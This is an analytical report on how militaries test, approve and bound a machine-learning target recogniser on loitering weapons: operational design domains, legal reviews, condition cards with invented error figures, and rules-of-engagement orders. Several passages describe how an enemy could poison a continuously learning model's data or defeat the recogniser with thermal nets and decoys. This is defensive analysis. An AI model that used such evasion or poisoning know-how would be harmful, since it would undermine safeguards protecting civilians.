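In Britain, JSP 936 covers all of the MOD's AI, not only weapons. Each major MOD organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee how its teams apply the policy. Teams can tailor their evidence to the risk, so the recogniser should need far more of it than a program that sorts invoices. They are expected to test the system and monitor whether it stays within its ODD. For a civil purchase, this includes working out the military delta. Tailoring keeps the work manageable, but the first judgement of risk matters a great deal, because a team that rates its own system as low-risk will collect less of the evidence that might prove the rating wrong.

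In a 2025 notice, the Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying, favours models that stay fixed within a defined ODD. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* gives the main reason. Testers can expose a fixed model to known scenarios and find its weaknesses before deployment, but a model that keeps learning may change when it meets conditions absent from the tests, and an enemy can manipulate the data it learns from. If the recogniser adjusted its weights after every flight, its 300 trials would have tested an earlier version of the model, not the one in use.

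Fixing the weights ensures only that software changes don't invalidate the test results. If an enemy unit starts using thermal nets, the results become misleading even though the weights haven't changed. The second half of the aviation rule, the defined ODD, therefore needs as much checking as the first half.

The European Defence Agency, which supports cooperation between EU defence ministries, published a white paper on trustworthy AI in defence in 2025. The paper is guidance because the agency cannot approve a member state's weapon, and each ministry still decides what evidence it will accept. But common guidance could make one country's test report easier for another to interpret. The coalition commander in Schraagen's example learned only that a foreign system had been "thoroughly tested", and would benefit from a report that listed the tested conditions in a shared format.

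### Legal review and new environments

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United Kingdom is a party to the protocol. The United States has not ratified it, but Directive 3000.09 requires a preliminary legal review before formal development and a full one before fielding.

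Lawyers check, among other things, whether a weapon can be aimed at a specific military objective. A weapon that cannot be is indiscriminate by nature and unlawful to use anywhere. Whether the recogniser passes this check depends on its error rates, which vary with conditions. If it wrongly reports fewer than 1% of look-alikes on farmland in dry weather, a lawyer cannot infer from that figure how often it will err in a town or in snow.

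Article 36 covers a "new weapon, means or method of warfare" and does not mention new environments. In its 2006 guide to these reviews, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) extends them to existing weapons that a state modifies, which would cover retraining. It is less clear whether an unmodified recogniser needs another review when a unit takes it somewhere new. One argument against another review is that commanders must judge the lawfulness of every attack anyway, and that repeating a full review for each location would be impractical. But commanders cannot correct for the recogniser's error rate in a new environment if nobody has measured it there.

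The most workable approach is for lawyers to approve the weapon for stated conditions. Only use outside those conditions then needs a new review, because the original approval didn't cover it. US policy can have the same effect, because a new environment that triggers the senior reviews also triggers the legal reviews.

### The counter-drone memo as a test case

On 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo to speed up approval of another kind of weapon, systems that detect and bring down small drones over US bases. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reprints the department's summary as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, which uses the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. Under the memo, once a weapon has passed a safety review, the armed services may review it again only if its "system, configuration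 and use case" are no longer the same or a "material change" has introduced a new risk.

The memo does not cover loitering weapons, but the recogniser is a useful test of the rule because its accuracy varies with conditions that the phrase "system, configuration and use case" does not clearly include. The table applies the rule to six changes.

| Change | Same system, configuration and use case? | Evidence needed |
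|---|---|---|
| A second unit on similar farmland, in similar weather | yes | none |
| Retrained model | no, the configuration differs | replay of stored recordings, then some new flights |
| New camera, same software | no, the configuration differs | new recordings in all tested conditions |
| Same weapon over snow | arguably yes | a wider ODD, then new trials |
| Enemy starts using thermal nets | yes | trials with nets |
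| Harvest brings 500 civilian machines | yes | a new estimate of wrong reports, and probably a lower permitted rate |

An engineer who looked only for changes in the weapon would notice the retraining and the camera change. Snow, nets and harvest traffic could be more dangerous, but they don't alter the weapon, so the engineer would miss them. Officials could interpret "material change" to include them, since each clearly creates a new risk. For a learned model, a sound definition would cover any change to the weights, sensor or image processing, any move to conditions outside the tested envelope, and any change in how often targets and look-alikes appear.

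Retraining should count as a change that requires review, even when the developers regard it as minor. In the radar tests, two separately trained networks of the same design both did well in the standard test but performed very differently in woodland. A retrained recogniser could therefore lose accuracy in rain while doing as well as before in dry weather.

If the testers kept the infrared recordings of their 300 passes over look-alikes, they can run a retrained model on them in a few hours. If it makes no wrong reports, the 3/n rule gives the same 1% bound as before, provided that the developers never tuned the model on those recordings. This becomes harder to ensure with every update. Some new flights are still necessary, because replay cannot show how the weapon would have flown if the new version had detected something earlier and turned towards it.

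Developers can help reviewers by recording what they changed. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes a Pentagon instruction, in effect since September 2026, under which teams record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. The instruction covers coding tools rather than recognisers, but the same kind of record would let a reviewer see whether a new recogniser differs from the approved one by a few images or by half its training data.

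### The case for speed

Slow approval also endangers people, because a base without a working defence stays exposed to drones while it waits. Hegseth's memo requires approval authorities to treat delay as an operational risk. The DoD Inspector General (2026) found over 20 department documents on the use of counter-drone systems in the United States and its territories, and some of their requirements contradicted one another. Reconciling them could take up officers' time without making anyone safer.

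Repeating a review also adds little if nothing relevant has changed. A second safety board that reads the same trial reports gains no new evidence about the same recogniser's error rate over the same farmland. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) describes a shared store of technical data, hazard assessments and approved safety measures, run by the Pentagon's counter-drone task force. For a learned model, such a store could be more useful than separate reviews, because testers could pool trials from different sites and see which conditions nobody had tried.

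The best argument for fast approval applies especially to learned models. When an enemy finds a way to defeat the recogniser, such as a net that hides vehicles, the safest response may be to retrain quickly. Directive 3000.09 requires proof that developers can reprogram a weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. If every retrained version then waited months for two senior reviews, units would spend those months using a version with a known fault. The word "substantially" lets officials avoid this delay for small corrections, but they must decide which corrections are small.

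### The case for caution

The memo puts more pressure on an official who refuses a request than on one who approves it. According to ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, any rejection needs a signed explanation and goes to the task force, and a requester who waits 30 days without an answer must notify the secretary's office. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a corrected version of 5 November tells officials to record a delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". Accounts of the memo describe no equivalent paperwork for an approval that rests on thin evidence. An official who doubts whether desert trials apply in Alaska will therefore find it easier to approve a request than to refuse it.

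The memo also tells officials to give interim or conditional approvals when testing supports a low or manageable risk. This could work well for a learned model if the approval is limited to conditions already tested. For example, the recogniser could have interim approval for rain up to 2 mm/h while testers fly more trials at 3 mm/h. Without that limit, units could use the weapon in the conditions that the remaining trials are meant to investigate.

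Legal reviews of counter-drone weapons should generally take no more than 10 days after the necessary information arrives. That is enough time to read a clear test report but not to commission missing trials. Lawyers could protect themselves by treating error rates for the intended conditions as necessary information, so that the 10 days begin only once they have those rates.

The Cipher Brief's *Defending the Homeland* describes an incident in February 2026 in which US border personnel near El Paso fired a military laser at what they took for drug cartel drones and hit metallic party balloons. The incident shows that an object nobody planned for can be mistaken for a target and fired on, even over home territory in peacetime. The account does not attribute the error to a learned model, so it is not evidence about the accuracy of any recogniser.

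Earlier orders had removed some checks on small drones. The Department of Defense's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025) exempts most drones in the two lightest groups, up to about 25 kg, from airworthiness and material release requirements. In material release, a service confirms that equipment is safe and suitable before issuing it to units. Cheap drones may not justify the full process, but a learned recogniser's errors can be as serious on a light drone as on a larger weapon.

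The least burdensome cautious policy is probably to reuse every earlier result and require new evidence only for conditions outside the tested envelope. A second unit operating on the same farmland would then need no repeat review. The policy works only if the approval lists the tested conditions, so that officials can compare new conditions with them.

### Who does the testing

Such a policy also needs testers who can say no. Under the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) sets standards for testing these weapons and for collecting data on them after fielding. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous staff, but its duties under the directive stayed the same.

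New organisations are taking on part of the testing. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, an office for unmanned systems is responsible for technology development and developmental testing, and a joint task force is responsible for operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate bill would give a proposed robotics command its own operational test authority. Bringing testers and users together should produce more realistic trials and faster corrections. But an organisation that has to deploy weapons by a deadline has a reason to accept a doubtful result, and the Pentagon wants its new Autonomous Warfare Command to reach initial capability by October 2027.

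The Pentagon division that teaches the department's responsible-AI guidelines is also short of staff. KJZZ reports that it had authority to hire ten people in 2023 and had filled three posts by February 2026. A shortage of reviewers would probably first affect the tedious work of comparing each new deployment of the recogniser with the tested conditions.

### The Geneva talks of November 2026

International rules could eventually make some of these checks compulsory. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, and its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. Their review conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November 2026, gave government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The News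 International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries wanted a binding treaty and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. The members decide by consensus, so any member can block a proposal.

The agreement creates no duty to test a weapon in the conditions where a state will use it, and none is likely before 2028. Existing humanitarian law still applies. The ICRC considers that autonomous weapons make it harder to comply with that law, particularly the rules protecting civilians, because their effects are hard to predict and limit (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026).

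The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons. If the experts take up this proposal, they will have to define "unpredictable", and for a learned model the definition would need to refer to the conditions of use. The recogniser's errors are fairly predictable on open farmland in light rain, where testers have counted them, but unknown over snow. A ban that classed whole weapons as predictable or unpredictable would either prohibit the recogniser on farmland or permit it over snow.

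## Telling commanders what the limits are

The officer who chooses a weapon for a mission has usually not seen the trials behind its approval. Before launching the example recogniser, that officer needs to know where testers flew it, how often it went wrong there, which conditions nobody has tested, and how current conditions compare with those in the trials. The ministry can put the first three in writing, but someone in the unit has to make the comparison, because conditions change by the hour.

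People easily infer what others can do from what they have seen them do. An officer who has watched a sergeant pick out tanks in dry weather will assume that he can also do it in drizzle, and will nearly always be right. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks's warning that this kind of inference from performance to competence does not work for AI systems. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) reports that Australian doctrine ties trust between commanders and subordinates to competence in the context of the assigned task. A commander cannot infer the context in which a recogniser is competent, so it has to be written down where the commander can read it.

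Hepworth and colleagues also describe mission command, a philosophy that many Western armies profess. Under it, leaders state their intent and set the level of risk, and subordinates decide how to carry out the task. Commanders need error rates to set that level, because a statement that the weapon is approved doesn't show how large the risk is.

### Four formats

| Format | Where tested | Error rate there | What was never tested | Comparison with today |
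|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single accuracy figure | no | only an average | no | no |
| Model card | yes | sometimes | yes, if it lists the gaps | left to the reader |
| Table of errors by condition | yes | yes | yes, if it keeps the empty rows | left to the reader |
| Map or forecast overlay | only as a colour | no | only as a colour | yes |

A single figure probably remains in use because it is easy to remember. Developers supply a model card with a model to describe its training data, intended uses and known weaknesses. The card is better suited to a buyer who has a week to read it than to an officer who has ten minutes.

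A map overlay can do the comparison for the officer. For each square and each hour of the forecast, planning software would look up the matching row of the error table and colour the square accordingly. Armed forces already use forecasts to predict how far away an infrared sensor will detect a target, so predicting recognition is not a large step. But the software can account only for conditions that can be mapped, namely weather, terrain and daylight. A square stays green even if an enemy unit in it hangs up thermal nets. Forecasts are also uncertain. If there is a 30% chance of more than 2 mm/h of rain at three o'clock, a green square will be wrong on about three such afternoons in ten. The overlay should therefore show that chance, or turn amber well before it reaches 30%.

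Without the table underneath, an officer cannot find out what a green square means. The two work best together.

### A card for the example recogniser

The figures in the card below are invented. The card applies to one fixed version of the recogniser with its score threshold set at 0.9. It shows the number of wrong reports on civilian tracked machines, with each pass made over a different machine. The upper bounds are at 95% confidence, calculated as for the earlier trials.

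| Conditions | Passes | Wrong reports | Upper bound | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, day | 300 | 0 | 1.0% | tested |
| Dry, night | 300 | 0 | 1.0% | tested |
| Rain up to 2 mm/h | 300 | 0 | 1.0% | tested |
| Rain from 2 to 4 mm/h | 40 | 3 | 18% | partly tested |
| Snow cover | 0 | – | none | untested |

The rest of the page needs only a few lines:

- Permitted rate of wrong reports: 1%.
- Where tested: open temperate farmland, range 0.5 to 2 km, look-down angle 20 to 50 degrees.
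- Missed targets: at most 8.8% in rain of 2 mm/h, possibly 15.5% in rain of 4 mm/h.
- No trials in any weather: thermal nets, decoys, medical vehicles on the target's chassis.
- Not valid after any change to the software or camera.

The rows total 3 wrong reports in 940 passes, or 0.3%, with an upper bound of 0.8%. That bound is lower than the bound for any single row because the total includes more trials. A ministry that published only the total could truthfully claim to have met its 1% limit, yet in the heavier rain the recogniser wrongly reported 7.5% of the machines. If 20 civilian machines are working in the search area, the expected number of wrong reports is 0.06 at the overall rate and 1.5 at the rate for heavier rain.

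The dangerous row has little effect because it supplies only 4% of the passes, and snow has no effect because it supplies none. A commander can get a better estimate by weighting each row's observed error rate by its share of the mission. For a four-hour search with three dry hours and one hour of rain at 3 mm/h, this gives 0.25 × 7.5%, or about 1.9%. The commander could also end the search an hour early and stay within the tested rows. If the forecast includes snow, no error rate is available for it, and the commander should not accept a total that leaves it out.

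The row marked "partly tested" already contains good evidence that the recogniser fails there. A recogniser with a true rate of wrong reports of 1% would make three or more in 40 passes less than 1% of the time. Officers in a hurry will skip the numbers and read only the status, which suggests that the testers ran out of time, so a fourth status, "failed", would be worth adding. The status also depends on the permitted rate. *Measuring Reliability* notes that combat may demand a much higher standard than training does, so a row that passes for a search exercise may fail for an attack.

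### The precedent of weapon-effects manuals

Commanders have long relied on tables like this. The US Joint Munitions Effectiveness Manuals, for example, give planners the estimated chance that a particular munition, delivered in a particular way, will damage a particular type of target. Planners are used to a bomb's effectiveness depending on the target and how the bomb is delivered, so they should find a recogniser's error table easy to accept.

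A weapon-effects table assumes that the planner has chosen the right target, whereas the recogniser's worst error is to pick the wrong one. A table of the recogniser's limits therefore needs rows for objects it might mistake for targets, such as excavators and ambulances. Engineers can also calculate roughly what a weapon will do between the tested points, as they can for launch envelopes, but they cannot do this for a recogniser.

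The card can also go out of date faster than a munitions table. An opponent can hang nets over a column of vehicles in an evening, whereas thickening a bunker enough to defeat a bomb takes months of digging and may be visible from the air. An officer who treats the card as another munitions table is likely to assume it holds for conditions between its rows and to rely on it for too long.

### Certified model cards

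In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, proposed that Congress make a defence model card compulsory. Before winning a contract, a supplier would have to show that its system meets standards of privacy, robustness, oversight, verification and explainability. The card would record the training data and their known gaps, the conditions in which testers validated the model, those in which it is likely to do worse, and the failures found in tests. It would also name uses for which the system is not certified, so that units know these limits before they enter combat.

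ARI's best example is Maven, a Pentagon programme that finds objects in drone and satellite images. Its image recogniser was first trained on Middle Eastern data, mainly from Afghanistan. It was of little use when analysts tried to follow refugee movements in Ukraine after the Russian invasion, and the programme had to add satellite images of Ukraine to the training data. A card with the line "no European training images" would have warned the analysts. ARI gives no error rates for either region, so it is unclear how much accuracy fell.

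Settling this before purchase makes sense because most of what determines a system's limits, such as its training data, is fixed by the time a unit receives it. But a card written before the contract rests largely on the supplier's tests, and it will be out of date after the first retraining unless someone is required to reissue it. The proposal also does not require the number of trials or confidence bounds. A supplier could comply by writing "performance may degrade in heavy rain", which would give a commander almost no help in deciding whether to launch in rain of 3 mm/h. Requiring an error table would fix this with fairly little work.

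### Systems that report their own competence

A printed card cannot account for changing light or weather. DARPA (2019), the Pentagon's research agency, announced its Competency-Aware Machine Learning programme because autonomous systems could not report when such changes altered their competence. DARPA's *CAML* lists mission planning and deciding how much autonomy to give a machine among the intended uses. Keller, in *Four U.S. technology companies take on self-aware artificial intelligence*, names SRI International, Raytheon BBN, Teledyne and BAE Systems as contacts for the programme and describes plans for demonstrations on military platforms.

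DARPA now lists the programme as complete but gives no results, and *CAML* (2023), an entry by the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, covers only the programme's aims. BAE's researchers published figures, but from simulated vehicles. *Towards Trust and Transparency in Deep Learning Systems* (Allen, 2021) describes BAE's project, which Allen led. A neural network on a simulated ground robot checked for obstacles within six metres. A second program compared each new image with the training images and predicted whether the network would be right. For one image, it found 8,312 similar training images and reported the situation to the user as "familiar" and "suitable".

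On the training images, the network was right 96% of the time, and the second program predicted whether it would be right with 98.8% accuracy. On test images with new obstacles, the two figures fell to 69% and 68%. Always predicting success would have been right 69% of the time there, so the self-assessment added nothing in the conditions where the network had become unreliable. Allen regards 68% as encouraging because it beats a coin toss, but that is a weaker baseline than always predicting success.

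Counting similar training images looked more promising. In a simulation of a camera falling out of its housing, the count dropped from about 10,000 to about 200. But a net over a vehicle would change the image much less than that fault did.

Planer and Sierchio (2022), in *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability*, report better results from the programme's second year, on a simulated car in rain, snow, dusk and darkness. The system identified the conditions that governed performance more than 95% of the time. Its performance estimates scored 80% for accuracy when it had to summarise them over a few combinations of conditions, and 99% when it could use all the detail it had learned. They do not report a test on new obstacles, the kind of test Allen's program had failed, and the company was assessing its own product.

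The gap between 80% and 99% matters for any short card, including the five-row one above. People can read a summary, but it merges cases that behave differently. The full detail would not help a commander much either, because BAE's program derived its own conditions from image features. Allen warns that these conditions are not guaranteed to correspond to anything a person can name. If a condition is labelled only "topic 3", an officer can't check a forecast for it as they could for "rain above 2 mm/h".

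Israelsen and colleagues point out that it is generally hard to tell whether an assessment of competence is correct. A recogniser's self-assessments therefore need their own trials in unfamiliar conditions, with their own error table. The printed card is the safer guide until the self-assessments have passed those trials.

### Whether people use the information

A correct card helps only if officers act on it. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, tested something similar on 155 people, none recruited as military staff, from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant had to get a simulated robot across a grid with hidden craters and could switch at any time between driving it and letting it drive itself. Before some tasks, the robot displayed its confidence on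 a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good". This rating came from 100 simulated runs of the task for some participants and was random for others.

Participants failed fewer tasks when they saw the informed ratings than when they saw none. The researchers report an effect of 0.22 on Cramér's V, a scale from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, but their test statistic and 904 tasks give about 0.15, a small effect. The evidence is also weaker than 904 results would suggest, because each person did several tasks and the researchers counted every task as a separate trial. Participants abandoned more tasks when they saw a rating, so some of the benefit came from not finishing the job. For a weapon, abandoning a task might be the right response to a bad forecast.

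People's stated trust in the robot hardly changed, but they drove more themselves after a poor rating and left more to the robot after a good one. They tended to do this whether or not the rating was accurate. Officers may follow a wrong card as readily as an accurate one, so a wrong card could do more harm than no card.

It is uncertain how far this applies to a headquarters. Officers have training and know that lives are at stake, whereas participants lost five bonus points for driving into a crater. The ratings also applied to whole tasks, not to separate conditions such as rain or darkness. A better test would be to give serving officers the same missions with either the 0.3% average or the five-row card, and count how often each group launched into heavy rain.

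An incident from the 2003 Iraq war suggests that military experience does not solve the problem. After a Patriot air-defence battery shot down a friendly aircraft, the US Army ordered crews to keep launchers on standby so that firing would take a deliberate human step. ARI recounts how a tactical director later ordered launchers back to ready status, meaning only to prepare, and the system automatically engaged another friendly aircraft. He either did not know that this would happen or forgot it under pressure, and the information, though it existed, was not in front of him when he gave the order.

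Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). ARI makes a similar argument about operators who have only seconds to respond. Much of the card's value therefore has to come before launch, when an officer has time to read that the recogniser made three wrong reports in 40 passes and to choose something else.

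### Keeping the limits from an opponent

The card would be almost as useful to an opponent as to a commander. It would help an opponent more than the bare ODD, because it ranks the recogniser's weak points and lists what nobody has tested. ARI warns that a capable intelligence service will study a system to find its failures and then trigger them.

Keeping the limits secret, however, mainly delays their discovery. Some loitering weapons will crash without exploding, and an opponent who recovers one intact may be able to test the recogniser directly. Even without a captured weapon, an enemy unit whose netted vehicles keep surviving will conclude that the nets work. Secrecy also hinders friendly forces, because crews who receive only a green or red light cannot work out what to do in conditions the card's author did not foresee, and allies are left in the position of Schraagen's coalition commander.

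Some rows of the card would help an opponent more than others. Knowing how the recogniser performs in rain only lets an opponent choose to move vehicles when it rains. A result for thermal nets is far more useful, because any unit with nets can act on it immediately. It would make sense to share the weather and terrain rows widely, down to the crew and across a coalition, and to restrict the rows on nets, decoys and jamming to the staff who plan the missions. The crew's version should still state that further limits exist and name the officer who holds them, so that crews don't assume the recogniser works in conditions the card leaves out.

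## Writing the limits into orders and rules of engagement

A condition card shows an officer the conditions in which the recogniser works, but it does not oblige anyone to stay within them. Orders do that, and armed forces spread their orders across several documents written by different staffs. A limit placed in the wrong document may reach the crew too late, or restrict weapons that do not use the recogniser.

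### What each instrument can carry

Rules of engagement (ROE) are orders from higher authority on when, where, against whom and how units may use force. The US definition, which the *Operational Law Handbook* (2020) quotes from joint doctrine, covers both starting and continuing an engagement. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) offers unclassified sample rules that any country can adapt, including one that permits attacks on declared hostile forces within a named area. It also says that ROE do not assign missions or give tactical instructions, so most of the detail about a weapon has to go elsewhere.

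| Instrument | Usual source | What it can carry for the recogniser | Time to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROE | government or senior headquarters | enemy forces, area, means of identification, tolerance for civilian harm | hours to days |
| Special instructions | air headquarters | software version, weather limits, confirmation procedure | about a day |
| Weapon control status | tactical commander | free, tight or hold | seconds to minutes |
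| Fire-support measures | ground headquarters | no-fire and restricted areas | minutes to hours |
| Airspace measures | airspace controllers | heights and time slots | minutes to hours |
| Mission data | launching unit | search boundary, clock, target class, score threshold | before launch, or by data link |

Weapon control status comes from air defence. "Free" lets crews fire at anything they have not identified as friendly, "tight" only at targets they have identified as hostile, and "hold" only in self-defence or on a direct order. For the recogniser, "hold" could mean that the weapon searches and reports without attacking. Ordering "hold" is the quickest way to stop an attack, but a one-word status cannot convey a limit such as the heaviest rain in which the recogniser may be used.

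Airspace measures can unintentionally put a weapon outside its tested conditions. Suppose a controller sets a ceiling of 300 m to keep the weapon clear of helicopters. Over flat ground, the range to a vehicle is the weapon's height divided by the sine of the look-down angle. At 20 degrees, the smallest angle in the recogniser's list, the maximum range is 877 m, so the far half of the declared range is unusable. With a ceiling of 150 m, no position would meet both the range and angle limits. The controller will not know this unless the special instructions include a minimum height.

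Mission data are the only instrument that the weapon's own software applies. The crew has to enforce every other limit.

### Permission to attack and evidence that the tool works

ROE grant or withhold authority, whereas a validity limit states the conditions in which testers have shown that a tool works. Officers can easily confuse the two. Suppose the ROE permit attacks on enemy forces throughout a district, with no condition about weather, and snow falls. Cole and colleagues take a restrictive approach, under which commanders have no authority, beyond self-defence, for any measure that the ROE leave out. Even under that approach, an officer who checks only the ROE will correctly conclude that the attack is authorised, and may launch a recogniser that nobody has tested over snow.

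The sample rules on identification have a similar gap. One of them lets the drafter choose which means of identification are sufficient from a list that includes thermal imaging. The people who wrote the rule in 2009 probably had in mind a person looking at a thermal image. Read literally, the rule might also allow identification based on a report from an infrared recogniser in any weather.

The opposite mistake is to read "tested" on the condition card as clearance to attack. The recogniser may work well on a dry night over open farmland, but if the ROE forbid firing across a river and the farmland is on the far side, the attack is still forbidden.

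A third mistake is to write the limit as a ban on attacking the target. An order such as "No attacks on vehicles in snow" would also stop a missile crew who can see the tank, and would give the enemy a safe area whenever it snowed. The order should restrict only the use of the recogniser.

A permitted use therefore has to satisfy three conditions. Let A be the situations in which the ROE and the law allow an attack, V the recogniser's validity envelope, and F the situations that planners forecast and took into account. An attack in situation x is permitted only if:

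x ∈ A ∩ V ∩ F

The third condition is needed even when the others are met. If planners expected three vehicles and the recogniser finds thirty, in good weather and inside the authorised area, the column may be a friendly unit on the wrong road. The operator should report back before anyone attacks, because the planners' information about the area is out of date.

Before launch, planners also need to check that F ⊆ V, meaning that testers have covered every condition in the forecast. If rain heavier than the tested limit may arrive at eight o'clock, the mission should end before then.

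### An order for the example recogniser

Armed forces generally classify their ROE for real operations, and the US standing ROE are secret, so it is hard to know whether any armed force has issued an order that sets limits on a learned model. The sample rules of Cole and colleagues leave spare numbers for new rules but include none on the conditions in which a learned model was tested. The order below is therefore invented.

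1. **Area.** Search and attack only inside Box K, 3 km by 4 km of open farmland. Do not attack within 300 m of the two marked farmsteads.
2. **Time.** 06:00 to 07:30. One weapon, one attack.
3. **Target.** The approved class of tracked vehicle, belonging to the declared hostile force. Use only the approved software version, with the score threshold at 0.9.
4. **Weather.** Visibility at least 3 km, rain no more than 1.5 mm/h on the unit's radar, no snow cover. The duty officer checks at launch and every 15 minutes.
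5. **Geometry.** Height 400 to 700 m, range 0.5 to 2 km, look-down angle 20 to 50 degrees.
6. **Civilians and look-alikes.** A drone crew searches the box before launch and keeps watching it. If they see civilians, a medical vehicle or any other tracked machine, the duty officer orders "hold".
7. **Confirmation.** Before the dive, the operator checks the vehicle and its surroundings in the live picture and confirms the attack. Without a picture there is no attack.
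8. **Waivers.** The brigade commander may allow searching without attack in rain up to 4 mm/h. Only the division commander may allow an attack outside the tested conditions, in writing and for this mission only. Nobody in the division may widen items 1 or 3.

The rain limit is the tested 2 mm/h minus the allowance for error in the unit's radar. Item 6 is stricter than the recogniser's condition list, which accepts up to five civilian vehicles per square kilometre, or 60 in a 12 km² box.

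Item 8 treats the limits differently because waiving each one has a different effect. The authority in items 1 and 3 comes from higher command. Cole and colleagues state that commanders may restrict the ROE they receive but cannot authorise their forces to exceed them. A higher authority can also retain a rule, which then stays dormant until a named commander activates it for a particular case, period, area or mission. The division commander's power in item 8 works in much the same way.

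Waiving the weather limit does not change how often the recogniser errs. In the invented trials in rain of 2 to 4 mm/h, it wrongly reported 3 of 40 civilian machines. Whoever signs the waiver accepts that risk on behalf of people in the box. The power to sign it should therefore lie with someone who has read the test results and will answer for the outcome, and no waiver can set aside the law of armed conflict.

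Drafters could put the weather limits in the ROE, where no subordinate could exceed them, but the ROE would then need changing each time the recogniser was retrained. A reasonable compromise is to use one of the spare numbers for a rule that permits identification by the recogniser only within its current approved limits, which the special instructions would list.

### Fog, or displaced civilians

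At 06:40, fog could cut visibility in Box K to 1 km, or the air could stay clear while several families fleeing the fighting drive into the box on tractors with trailers.

| Instrument | Fog | Displaced civilians |
|---|---|---|
| ROE | authority to attack is unchanged | attack only if the limits on civilian harm still allow it |
| Special instructions | item 4 fails, so no attack | item 6 fails, so no attack |
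| Weapon control status | duty officer orders "hold" | duty officer orders "hold" |
| Fire-support measures | unchanged | headquarters draws a no-fire area around the families and their route |
| Airspace measures | slot stays reserved until the weapon has left | the same, with room for a second observation drone |
| Mission data | no entry for visibility, so no automatic effect | no entry for people, so no automatic effect |

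The evidence that the recogniser works does not cover fog, but the authority to attack still stands. A patrol close enough to identify the vehicle may still destroy it with its own missile. If the fog clears by 07:10, the duty officer can check visibility and lift the hold.

The families' presence changes whether an attack would be lawful and within the ROE, even though the thermal image is no worse and every weather limit still holds. The last step of Cole and colleagues' eleven-step targeting checklist permits the attack but requires the unit to keep monitoring and to reassess if circumstances change. The staff therefore cannot rely on a visibility reading and have to go back to the earlier questions, including how much civilian harm to expect, whether another target would serve as well with less risk, and whether they can give a warning.

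In both cases the weapon keeps searching until someone sends "hold". Item 7 rules out an attack when the data link has failed, but only if the crew loaded that requirement into the mission data.

### Limits for software and limits for people

Software can enforce the time limit with a clock. The area limit is harder to enforce because it has to apply to the vehicle's position as well as the weapon's. A weapon at the edge of Box K, looking down at 20 degrees, can detect a vehicle 2 km away that is almost 1.9 km outside the box. The software must estimate the vehicle's position, and at that distance and angle, a one-degree error in the camera's angle shifts the estimate by about 100 m. The boundary in the mission data should therefore lie well inside the boundary in the order. Range and angle limits depend on the same measurements, all of which satellite jamming can disrupt.

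A weapon can partly enforce weather limits if it carries a suitable sensor or receives readings from the ground. Limits concerning civilians and look-alikes depend on human judgement, and a person rather than the recogniser has to check compliance with a ban on excavators.

Some legally decisive facts do not show in the vehicle's image. If a crew climbs out to surrender, their vehicle still matches the target class. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that a system working from a general target profile cannot reliably interpret ambiguous gestures, which people can judge only in context.

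An order should specify who or what enforces each item. In the example, the software enforces items 2 and 5, and most of item 1. The duty officer is responsible for item 4, the drone crew and duty officer for item 6, and the operator for item 7. The software enforces only part of item 3, because it checks a vehicle's class but cannot identify which army the vehicle belongs to.

### Who verifies the target after launch

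Military staffs normally choose a target in several steps. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes how NATO narrows a pool of candidates. Political leaders decide which sets of targets planners may consider. Staff later check that each candidate is lawful and that the rules of engagement allow an attack on it. Finally, the attacking unit must positively identify the target as the one the staff validated.

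With the recogniser, the staff validate only a class of vehicle. Nobody knows yet which individual vehicle the weapon will find, so everything that depends on it is left until after launch. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that a false identification by an autonomous weapon can lead immediately to a lethal attack, with no person in between.

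Attackers have a legal duty to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. Lawyers disagree about what this duty requires. The ICRC holds that when commanders activate the weapon, they must assess every possible strike across the whole area and period in which it will operate, including foreseeable changes. Sari replies that the duty concerns the actual object attacked, so nobody can fully meet it when activating the weapon.

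Sari divides the duty into gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding the target's legal character and singling out the individual target. In the example order, the camera and the drone crew gather information. The test results and the duty officer's weather checks help show how reliable it is. The staff largely decide the target's legal character when they choose a class of armoured vehicle, and the recogniser and the operator single out the vehicle. If a commander deleted item 7, the recogniser alone would single out the vehicle, and its error rate in the current weather would become part of the legal question.

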